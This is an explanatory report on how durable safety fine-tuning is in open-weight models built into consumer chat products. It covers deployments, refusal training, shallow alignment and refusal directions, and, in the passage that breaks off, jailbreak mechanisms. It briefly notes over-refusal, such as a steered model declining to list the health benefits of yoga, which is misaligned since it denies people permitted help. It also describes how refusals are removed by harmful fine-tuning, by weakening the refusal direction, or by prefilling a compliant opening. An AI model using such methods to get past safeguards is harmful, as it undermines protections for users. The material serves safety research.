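# Robustness of safety fine-tuning in open-weight models deployed inside consumer products

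## How open-weight models end up in consumer chat products

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China have released such models. Other companies use them to build products such as customer-service assistants, shopping helpers, coding tools and fictional characters that people chat with. Before releasing a model, developers usually follow the main training run with safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

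Companies often build chat products on open-weight models they did not train. A company may train the model further on its own data, write a system prompt and add other software around the model, and any of these steps can change how often the product refuses requests. Someone who downloads the same weights can make similar changes without building a product. How well safety fine-tuning holds therefore depends on who has access to the model and what they can change.

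### What weights are, and what follows from publishing them

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. In symbols, the model is p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities for any given text.

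Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the model text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the same weights to make a refusal a likely continuation of text that contains a harmful request. Because the refusal behavior isn't stored separately, further changes to the weights can make refusals less likely.

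Published weights are ordinary files. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a cheap external drive. At lower numerical precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 or 5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. According to HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, a release lets people run the model on their own computers, study how it works and modify it for their own needs. Many people call these models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Scientific American, September 2026), calls the term imprecise because the developers do not usually release the training data or code.

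Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Hall points out that they can restrict how people use a model and change its safeguards as new risks emerge. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse, without changing its weights. The developer of a closed model can retrain it, and every customer gets the corrected version once it goes live. The developer of an open-weight model can also retrain it and publish the result, but the copies people have already downloaded don't change. Those copies run with no connection to the developer, who has no full list of the people holding them and no way to push an update. Taking the file off the download page only stops new downloads from that page. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) notes that a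 downloaded model can also stay in use even if its developer later changes the legal terms for newer versions.

Developers also adapt open-weight models and release the results as new models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, described how a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. A flaw in the original model's safety fine-tuning may survive in thousands of these derivatives, and a correction to the original reaches a derivative only if its maintainer rebuilds it from the corrected version.

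### The path of a message through a chat product

A traveller might ask a booking company's assistant about a refund. The booking company is the product builder, meaning the company that puts a model into a chat product, whether or not it trained the model. Its software puts a system prompt before the traveller's question and sends both to the model, along with the earlier messages in the conversation. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that tell the model what role to play, which subjects to avoid and what tone to take.

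In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta engineers Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of one such product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's input is a single text containing the system prompt, the instructions for the particular character and the conversation history, in that order. Markers in the text separate the builder's rules from the user's words, but the model gives the rules priority only to the extent that it was trained to.

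Many products run the user's message through a filter before the main model answers. A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks messages or answers and blocks harmful ones. If the input filter flags the message, the user gets a stock reply and the main model never processes the request. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, which an output filter may check before the user sees it. The system behind Meta's characters automatically rejects both unsafe prompts and unsafe model responses.

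One product can contain several models. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes customer-facing chatbots in which a cheap model quickly decides how to handle a query, or whether it breaks a content policy, and a more advanced model writes the answer. The two models may come from different developers.

Safety measures can be built into the model's weights, the system prompt or separate filters. The developer trains refusals into the weights, but anyone with a copy of the weights can change them. The product builder writes the system prompt and can rewrite it in minutes, but its effect depends on the model following it. The builder also chooses the filters. Because a filter is a separate program, it keeps working when someone retrains the main model, but it protects only the traffic that passes through it. Avijit Ghosh,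 a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall, "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model." Ghosh was talking mainly about agents, AI systems that can act on a computer, but the remark applies equally to chat products.

### Three levels of access

| Who | Weights | System prompt | Filters | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | No access | Cannot edit it, can try to talk the model out of it | Has to get past them | Jailbreaks |
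| Product builder | Can retrain them, if it has its own copy | Writes it | Chooses them | Refusals weaken by accident |
| Self-hoster | Can retrain or edit them | Writes it or leaves it out | Can leave them out | Deliberate removal of safeguards |

A chat user can only type into the finished product, but may spread an attack over several messages in one conversation, which researchers call a multi-turn attack. Some products give users' words more weight than others do. Meta, for example, lets members of the public write the traits and instructions of its characters, and these become part of the model's standing instructions. Nie and colleagues report that the system automatically rejects any new character that fails a required safety rule, and that human reviewers handle ambiguous cases.

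Product builders have far more control over the model, and most have no wish to weaken its safety training. They usually do benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data such as past customer dialogues. This changes the same weights that produce refusals, so a builder can damage the safety training by accident. Not every builder can fine-tune the model. One that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company and uses it over the internet may control only the system prompt and the filters.

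A self-hoster is anyone who runs a downloaded model on hardware they control. Self-hosting takes less skill than it may seem. In *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?*, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk describes building an imitation of herself to chat with, based on her own diary. She ran a model with 8 billion weights on an M1 MacBook Air with the wifi switched off, and setting it up took about four hours. The model was a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. Her purpose was harmless, but no company filtered the conversation, she controlled the system prompt, and no outsider could have seen or stopped what she typed. A self-hoster with other aims can go on to safeguard removal, which means deliberately altering or steering the model so that it stops refusing.

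A large group of hobbyists falls between ordinary chat users and self-hosters. ChinaTalk describes SillyTavern, a free role-play program that people connect to a language model of their choice. One of its founding developers knew of at least two Chinese communities built around it, each with more than 100,000 members. People who use it with a rented model write their own instructions but cannot change the weights, while those who use it with a downloaded model are full self-hosters. ChinaTalk also reports that strict moderation on role-play sites drives users to other sites or to models on their own machines. A builder that tightens its filters may therefore lose some users to a setting with no filters.

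### Compliance rate and attack success rate

Research on refusals repeatedly uses two measures. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed according to a stated criterion.

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful requests in plain words. It answers 10 and refuses the rest, for a compliance rate of 10 / 200, or 5%. The tester then rewrites each request with five different jailbreaks, for a total of 1,000 attempts, and 150 of them produce a harmful answer. The attack success rate is 150 / 1,000, or 15%.

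The same test can yield different figures. Those 150 successes might fall on 90 of the 200 requests, so an attacker who tries all five jailbreaks would get an answer to 45% of the requests. Some researchers also call that figure the attack success rate, so comparing two studies requires knowing how many tries each request got. The judging matters as much. A lenient judge counts every answer that is not a refusal, while a stricter one counts only answers that would help someone do harm. If only 60 of the 150 meet the stricter standard, the rate falls to 6%.

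Neither number measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on both and be useless. Product builders watch false refusals closely because they annoy customers. Nie and colleagues consistently had annotators mark whether a response was a false refusal, and they tracked how often their model sounded preachy. Commercial pressure favors fewer refusals, and a builder who trains a model to refuse less needs a separate check that it still refuses when it should.

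### Which products run on open-weight models

No public register lists which models chat products use. The evidence comes from executives' statements to investors, companies' answers to official questions, suppliers' advertisements about their customers, and engineers' published papers. It is enough to show that consumer chat products commonly use open-weight models, but not to estimate what share of them do.

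Price is the reason companies give most readily for using open-weight models. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, told investors on an August 2026 earnings call that open-source models cost the company less than 8% of what it would pay for comparable closed ones, though that figure depends on which models he counted as comparable. Capelouto attributes part of the saving to a version of Qwen, fine-tuned on Pinterest's data, that supports tools such as shopping assistants and chatbots. The fine-tuning matters more for the durability of safety training, because the model behind Pinterest's tools is no longer the one that Alibaba released and tested.

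In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairs oppose this use and want Chinese models out of federal contract work. But their facts about the three companies they examined come largely from the companies' own documents and answers, which makes them some of the strongest evidence available.

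Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) reports that Airbnb's AI resolves nearly 45% of customer inquiries, though this figure covers all of the company's AI, not just Qwen.

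DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It said that one of them was embedded in a larger system and could take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding projects and inventory as the uses across the three companies, so these models may not all be in chat products.

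A company can build on an open-weight model and sell the result under its own name. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold its Composer 2 model as its own. Users then discovered that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and a Cursor co-founder later admitted that it was "a miss" not to have mentioned the Kimi base from the start (Fortune, 2026). Cursor's customers are programmers and its product is only partly a chatbot, but a company building companion apps or shopping assistants could do the same.

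Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely companies use these models, and download counts are the usual substitute. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year. However, download counts don't measure the number of users, because one copy may serve millions of customers while another may never be used.

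Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters, matters more for safety than most because many of its users are minors. The company began with its own models. In August 2024 it announced that it would make greater use of other developers' models alongside its own and put more resources into post-training, the stage of training that includes fine-tuning, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* cites a Financial Times report in which the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that Character.AI had mostly stopped competing with other developers to build language models. In 2025 his successor, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism.

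Srivastava and Modi, engineers at the hosting company DigitalOcean, write that Character.AI uses "multiple models like Qwen, Mistral and more", and describe how they sped up one of them, Qwen3-235B Instruct. The chip maker AMD says a production deployment at Character.AI is based on that model. These are marketing documents, but these suppliers ran the workload themselves and had little reason to misname the model. In January 2026 DigitalOcean said that the app handled over a billion queries a day and ran on both proprietary and open-source models. A Character.AI user may therefore be talking to any of several models, each with different safety training.

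Meta's characters, a separate product from the Meta AI assistant, are the best-documented case of an open-weight model in a mass-market chat product, although Meta is unusual in having also trained the model. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, launched the product publicly in July 2024 and released eight more versions by April 2025, each fine-tuned partly on data from real conversations. Every round of training also included Meta's internal safety data and the data from Llama 3.1's original post-training, and a new version went live only after automated evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. A company that downloads Llama and trains it on customer dialogues can copy the procedure but lacks most of that data. Meta's characters therefore run on a further-trained version of the weights that anyone can download, and a test of one model is at best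 indirect evidence about the other.

Chinese model makers also run consumer apps. MiniMax was a character-chat company before it became known for its models, and ChinaTalk reports that its largest source of revenue is still the character app Xingye, called Talkie abroad. In January 2026 the company presented M2-her, a model designed for role-play. ChinaTalk does not say whether M2-her's weights are public, so the app is weaker evidence of open-weight use than the Airbnb and Character.AI cases. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights and also offer their own chat apps, DeepSeek and Kimi. In these apps, one company controls the weights, the system prompt and the filters. Outsiders can download a model of the same name, but without the app's system prompt and filters, and with no guarantee that the app runs exactly the published version.

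Role-play is the largest use of open models by tokens, ahead of coding, according to a 2025 study cited by ChinaTalk. The study was by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In role-play, the user asks the model to stop being a careful assistant and become someone else.

### Chatbots that do not name their model

Capelouto, a reporter, held dozens of conversations with companies' branded chatbots and asked what they were built on. Almost all refused to name the model, even when the question was inventive. Kayak's travel assistant credited "the fine folks at Kayak, with a little help from some AI wizards." A spokesperson later said that it runs on OpenAI's technology. The trial shows that an ordinary customer has little chance of finding out which model a chatbot uses by asking it. It was informal, with no published list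 of products or count of refusals, and does not show how many of the chatbots that didn't name their model run on open weights.

Products are harder for outsiders to test when companies do not name the underlying model. A researcher who knows that a product runs on a particular Qwen model can download that model, measure its attack success rate, and compare it with the product's to see how much the builder's changes raised or lowered it. Without the name, the researcher can only score the product as a whole and cannot tell which part produced a refusal. For example, Hilton's travel planner often declined or cut off its answers to political questions, especially about China, and Capelouto had wondered whether a Chinese model might be behind such behaviour. Hilton's spokesperson said the planner used Claude Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, and Capelouto attributed the behaviour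 to ordinary content moderation.

Results also go out of date without anyone outside noticing. Meta's eight versions in about nine months average roughly one every five weeks, and a jailbreak that worked one month may fail the next, or the reverse.

Keeping the base model secret also hinders attackers, though probably only slightly. Someone who knows the base model can download it, practise jailbreaks in private, and try only the successful ones on the product. But the number of popular open-weight models is limited, so an attacker who doesn't know which one a product uses can practise on several. Users soon identified the model under Composer 2 without Anysphere's help.

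The House committee chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from, for buyers to consult. Amit Jain, chief executive of the model company Luma AI, told Capelouto that such transparency is "impossible to implement" from an engineering standpoint, partly because companies combine so many models. That seems too strong for the builders in question, since Airbnb, DoorDash and Hilton were all able to name their models once somebody with enough standing asked. A harder problem is that a name identifies only the base model, so a tester would know which weights to download, but not how the builder's fine-tuning changed them or which filters the product uses.

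## How refusals are trained and what the training changes inside the model

A language model that has had only its main training run will usually answer a harmful request, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The base versions, which had no safety fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively. The released chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1%.

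Ai2, an American research institute, publishes the weights, training data and training procedure for its Olmo 3 models, so an outsider can retrace how a base version becomes a chat version. Companies also choose these models for products. Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, picked Olmo 3 for AI that organisations run on infrastructure they manage, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (November 2026).

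### Example refusals and the supervised loss

Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes three stages of training after the main run. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ai2 collected about 2.27 million prompts. Roughly 90,000 of them, or 4%, came from three safety datasets, and Ai2 used DeepSeek R1 to generate the example answers to those.

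For one example, the training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; θ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, yₜ is its t-th token, y₍<t₎ is all the answer tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights. The sum runs over every token of the answer. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms), but at 90% it adds only 0.1. The tokens to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most effect on the training.

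When a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the tokens the base model finds unlikely are mostly at the start of the refusal. The base model was trained on plenty of text in which someone apologises and declines, so it can predict the rest of a refusal from its first words.

A developer also has to include harmless requests with ordinary answers in the training data, or the model will learn to refuse too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, kept general instruction data in its mix because the safety data paired short requests almost exclusively with refusals.

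### Training on preferences

In the second stage, the developer shows the model two answers to the same prompt and trains it to favor one. *How I Aligned Your Model* gives a simple way to make such pairs for refusals. The model under training answers each harmful prompt three times. If it gives at least one refusal and at least one unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected one.

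Ai2 used Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, for this stage. In its standard form, the loss for one pair is:

L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log( p(y_c | x; θ) / p(y_c | x; θ₀) ) − log( p(y_r | x; θ) / p(y_r | x; θ₀) ) ] )

The chosen answer is y_c and the rejected answer is y_r. The weights being trained are θ, and θ₀ is a frozen copy of them from the start of the stage. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets the constant β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

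When training starts, θ equals θ₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the refusal twice as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. The bracket becomes log 2 + log 10, about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer ten times less likely by making only its first token ten times less likely. The loss falls by the same amount as if the change were spread over the whole answer.

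Preference training can also reduce unnecessary refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. SFT improved the wording of the model's refusals, but the model still refused too many harmless requests. After DPO, it refused 11% of harmless requests and still refused every harmful request in the test.

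Ai2's own pairs for the Think model teach refusals less directly. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets. For every prompt, Ai2 took the chosen answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. This does not guarantee that a harmful prompt gets one refusal and one harmful answer. If both models refused, the pair teaches something about how to refuse well but little about when to refuse.

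### Training on rewards

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a program or another model scores them. Ai2's method compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − mean of r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_G)

G is the number of answers, r is the score or reward, and Aᵢ, the advantage, is how far answer i beat the group's average. Training then increases the following quantity, which leaves out a small correction for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them:

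J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Aᵢ )

N is the total number of tokens in the group. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. The clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, which the developer sets to keep any single update small. Tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens from the other answers become less likely.

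A developer using this method to train refusals might give a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for answering it. If three of the four responses in a group are refusals, the average reward is 0.75, so each refusal has an advantage of 0.25 and the harmful answer has an advantage of −0.75. If all four are refusals, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Ai2 removes such groups to save computing power.

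Ai2 did not use the stage to train refusals. Its prompts cover mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, and none of the datasets is listed as safety data. Nvidia also devoted most of the reinforcement learning for a newer model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), to other tasks, but ended with a separate round of learning from human feedback meant to improve robustness and the overall quality of interactions.

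Ai2 reports a safety score after each stage, where higher is better. The Instruct models in the table answer without writing out their reasoning first.

| Stage | Safety prompts for Think 7B | Score, Think 7B | Score, Instruct 7B | Score, Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 90,000 of 2.27 million | 65.8 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| DPO | about 12,000 of 200,000 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | none listed, of about 105,000 | 70.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

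The larger Instruct model scored best after the first stage and lost about three points in the second. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured a similar loss in much smaller models, which refused less often as they went through DPO on general-purpose preference data. The size of the drop depended on the text used at the very end of their main training run. So the developer's own later training can weaken refusals before any product builder starts working with the model.

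### The first few words of an answer

Refusals tend to start with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable". They then forced the two base models, which had no safety training, to begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model that has learned only how to begin a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as a fully trained one.

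To see whether the chat models had in fact learned much more than that, they compared each one with its base model, token by token. At position k of an answer, the divergence between the two is:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v | x, y₍<k₎; θ_chat) log [ p(v | x, y₍<k₎; θ_chat) / p(v | x, y₍<k₎; θ_base) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Dₖ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the base and chat models give identical probabilities for the next token, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The researchers computed it along the same fixed set of harmful answers for both models. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

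A toy example shows why this matters. Suppose that a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it gets a harmful request. In the remaining 2% it opens compliantly, and it then continues to a harmful answer 95% of the time. If a refusal opening never leads to harm, then:

P(harm) = 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

A tester who sends plain harmful requests will find that the model complies with 1.9% of them. But when its response already begins with a compliant opening, the model produces harmful content in 95% of cases.

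A second model might begin its response compliantly 38% of the time but produce harmful content in only 5% of those cases, because it usually corrects itself. Its compliance rate is 0.38 × 0.05, which is also 1.9%, so the usual refusal test cannot distinguish the two models.

The divergence reflects this difference. Suppose the base version of the first model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and continues a compliant opening harmfully 97% of the time. If each step has only two possible outcomes, the divergence is about 2.2 at the opening and 0.006 at the continuation.

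Real models are less extreme than the first toy model. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The figure rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. The model still resisted in some cases even deep into an answer, but far less often than its near-perfect refusal rate without prefilling would suggest.

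They trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. The group of four refusals above, from which the model learned nothing, is the extreme case.

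Later work suggests that the pattern is common but depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of a harmful answer in three models. Changing how DPO was staged roughly tripled the total suppression. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, so standard DPO also suppressed tokens that far into an answer, but less strongly.

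A refusal also doesn't need a stock opening. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that only stated that the model would not help, and another on refusals that only explained why the request was a problem. After training on 1,024 examples, the copy trained on reasons complied with 3% and 1% of the requests in two harmful sets, compared with 1% and 0% for the copy trained on bare statements. On two sets of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the copy trained on reasons answered 71% and 64%, while the other answered only 24% and 26%. For a product builder, training on the stock phrase would therefore mean many more false refusals and very little extra safety, at least against plain requests.

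Refusal training is shallow in its effect on what the model writes, but the model's internal state can still indicate harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal state at those markers. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from that state as the answers got longer.

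### The refusal direction

For every token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations, and each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then took the difference between the two averages:

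r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Here μ_harmful is the average activation over the harmful instructions, at one chosen layer and token, and μ_harmless is the same average over the harmless ones. The vector r points from μ_harmless to μ_harmful. We can measure how far a new request's activation lies along r, and this number tends to be high for requests that the model refuses.

The token used to extract the refusal direction is always one of the markers that chat software places between the user's message and the model's answer. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of those markers. The refusal direction and the few-tokens finding may therefore describe the same decision, the first in the model's internal activations and the second in its output.

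Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They also showed that it influences whether a model refuses. When they strengthened it, models refused harmless requests, and one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they weakened it, models refused harmful requests less often.

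Harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in their content and in the answers they get, so the average difference between a model's activations on the two sets reflects both. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025, finding one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal at the markers after it. The separation matters for customised models because Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that harmfulness stays readable at the request even in models that have largely stopped refusing.

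### Several directions, and cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, it found several directions that each controlled refusal and barely affected one another. Each further direction had a weaker effect than the last. This could mean a model has only a limited number of them, or just that the search gets harder with each added condition.

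The same work described refusal in terms of cones. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, give the definition:

C = { α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ : every αⱼ ≥ 0 }

The arrows b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to one another, and each α is zero or greater. The cone is a single direction when there is one arrow and a quarter of a plane when there are two, and every arrow in that quarter counts as a refusal direction.

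Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering different reasons to decline a request, including hate speech, help with crimes, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions were between 53 and 66 degrees apart, and several were close to a right angle. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the others. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so the angles are approximate.

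Despite those angles, strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The style of the refusal differed, for instance in whether the model cited a policy or asked for more detail. Inside the model, Joad and colleagues found a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, along with many specialised features that shape the wording.

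This result explains why a single direction could work so well in 2024. A direction that overlaps with the shared core is enough to change the refusal rate, even though it poorly describes how the model arrives at a refusal. For example, after the safety direction was weakened, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that it should decline for reasons other than safety.

The training method also affects how a model computes refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on written reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. A refusal direction measured in one model therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

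### Whether concentrated refusals are easily lost

If refusals depend on a few tokens and a few directions, a small change to the weights may be enough to remove them. Qi and colleagues tested the role of the tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.8% to 81.6% in Gemma. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a much weaker one for later tokens. With these penalties, the shares of harmful answers were 4.6% and 1.9%, respectively. In these two models, then, fine-tuning did most of its damage by changing the opening of the answer.

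But concentration is a poor predictor of whether a particular change will do damage. The early tokens dominated in both chat models, yet when the researchers fine-tuned both on harmless dialogue summaries, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama and only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Cao and colleagues varied the training data instead and found that Llama-3.1-8B lost many of its refusals after training on general instructions and almost none after training on mathematics or medical questions. A concentrated mechanism is vulnerable when new training happens to affect it, but much ordinary training does not.

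A wider refusal mechanism doesn't guarantee safety either. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, its refusal cone rotated away from its original position, harmful requests activated the cone less, and attacks succeeded more often. Because these changes happened together, the experiment can't establish that the cone's movement caused the loss of safety, but it does show that having several refusal directions didn't prevent it. Qi's group also trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which raised the divergence at later positions. That copy was more robust to harmless fine-tuning but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

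Concentration also makes the refusal mechanism easier to repair. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took a medical derivative of Llama-2-7B-Chat and strengthened the original model's refusal direction in the derivative's weights. This reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, while using the direction measured in the derivative itself reduced it only to 25%. The original direction had evidently survived the medical training in a usable form. This seems at odds with the rotating cone, but that model had been trained on harmful answers rather than medical text.

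Nguyen and colleagues looked for a method that would spread refusal over many components, preserve general ability and leave refusals correctable through small edits. None of their three methods did all of this. A developer who spreads refusals out to protect them may therefore have to give something up, possibly the ability to correct them through small edits.

### From a model's internals to a chat product

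Researchers made all of these measurements on models they ran themselves, with full access to the weights and without a product's system prompt or filters. In a product, a filter may catch a harmful answer partway through when the model's shallow refusals fail, and a system prompt may undermine even deep refusals.

The models studied are also smaller than many of those in products. Qi's group used models with 7 billion weights and Arditi's used models with at most 72 billion, while one of the models behind Character.AI has 235 billion. Models that reason before answering add further uncertainty, because their first few tokens are part of the reasoning, not the reply the user sees.

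Knowing the base model and its training recipe would not be enough to predict which jailbreaks work on a deployed model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), small models trained with the same SFT and DPO recipe but different random seeds were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. A product builder's own fine-tuning is likely to change a model more than a new seed does.

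Someone who hosts a model themselves can choose the first words of its reply, and so can customers of some rented models. A chat user normally has to find a message that makes the model produce a compliant opening on its own.

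## Jailbreak tests on the model alone

A chat user can only use words to get past a model's refusals. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched research published since 2022 and catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks, many of them variations on a few ideas. Researchers mostly test such attacks on the model alone, without a product's system prompt or filters, so the results reflect the safety fine-tuning and not the other defences a finished product has against the same attacks.

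### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the two classic explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make it impossible to do all three. The second is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety fine-tuning covers a narrower range of inputs than the main training run. A model learns to read many languages, codes and formats, but most of its example refusals answer plain requests in a few languages, so it may understand a harmful request in a form that it has not learned to refuse.

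Jailbreaks that assign a persona rely on competing objectives. The user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, and staying in character then requires an answer that the safety training discourages. Fiction works similarly, because a model that has learned to help writers tends to supply the details a scene needs. Companion apps need models that are good at role-play and fiction, so their builders can't simply remove these skills through training.

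Persuasion jailbreaks state the request openly and add reasons to grant it, such as a claim that the user is a researcher or an official. Context sometimes changes the right answer. A nurse asking about a lethal dose has a stronger case for getting an answer than an anonymous stranger, but the model can't check who the user is.

Machine-optimised text exploits the same conflict without making any argument. A program searches for a string s that, added to a harmful request x, makes a compliant opening y as likely as possible:

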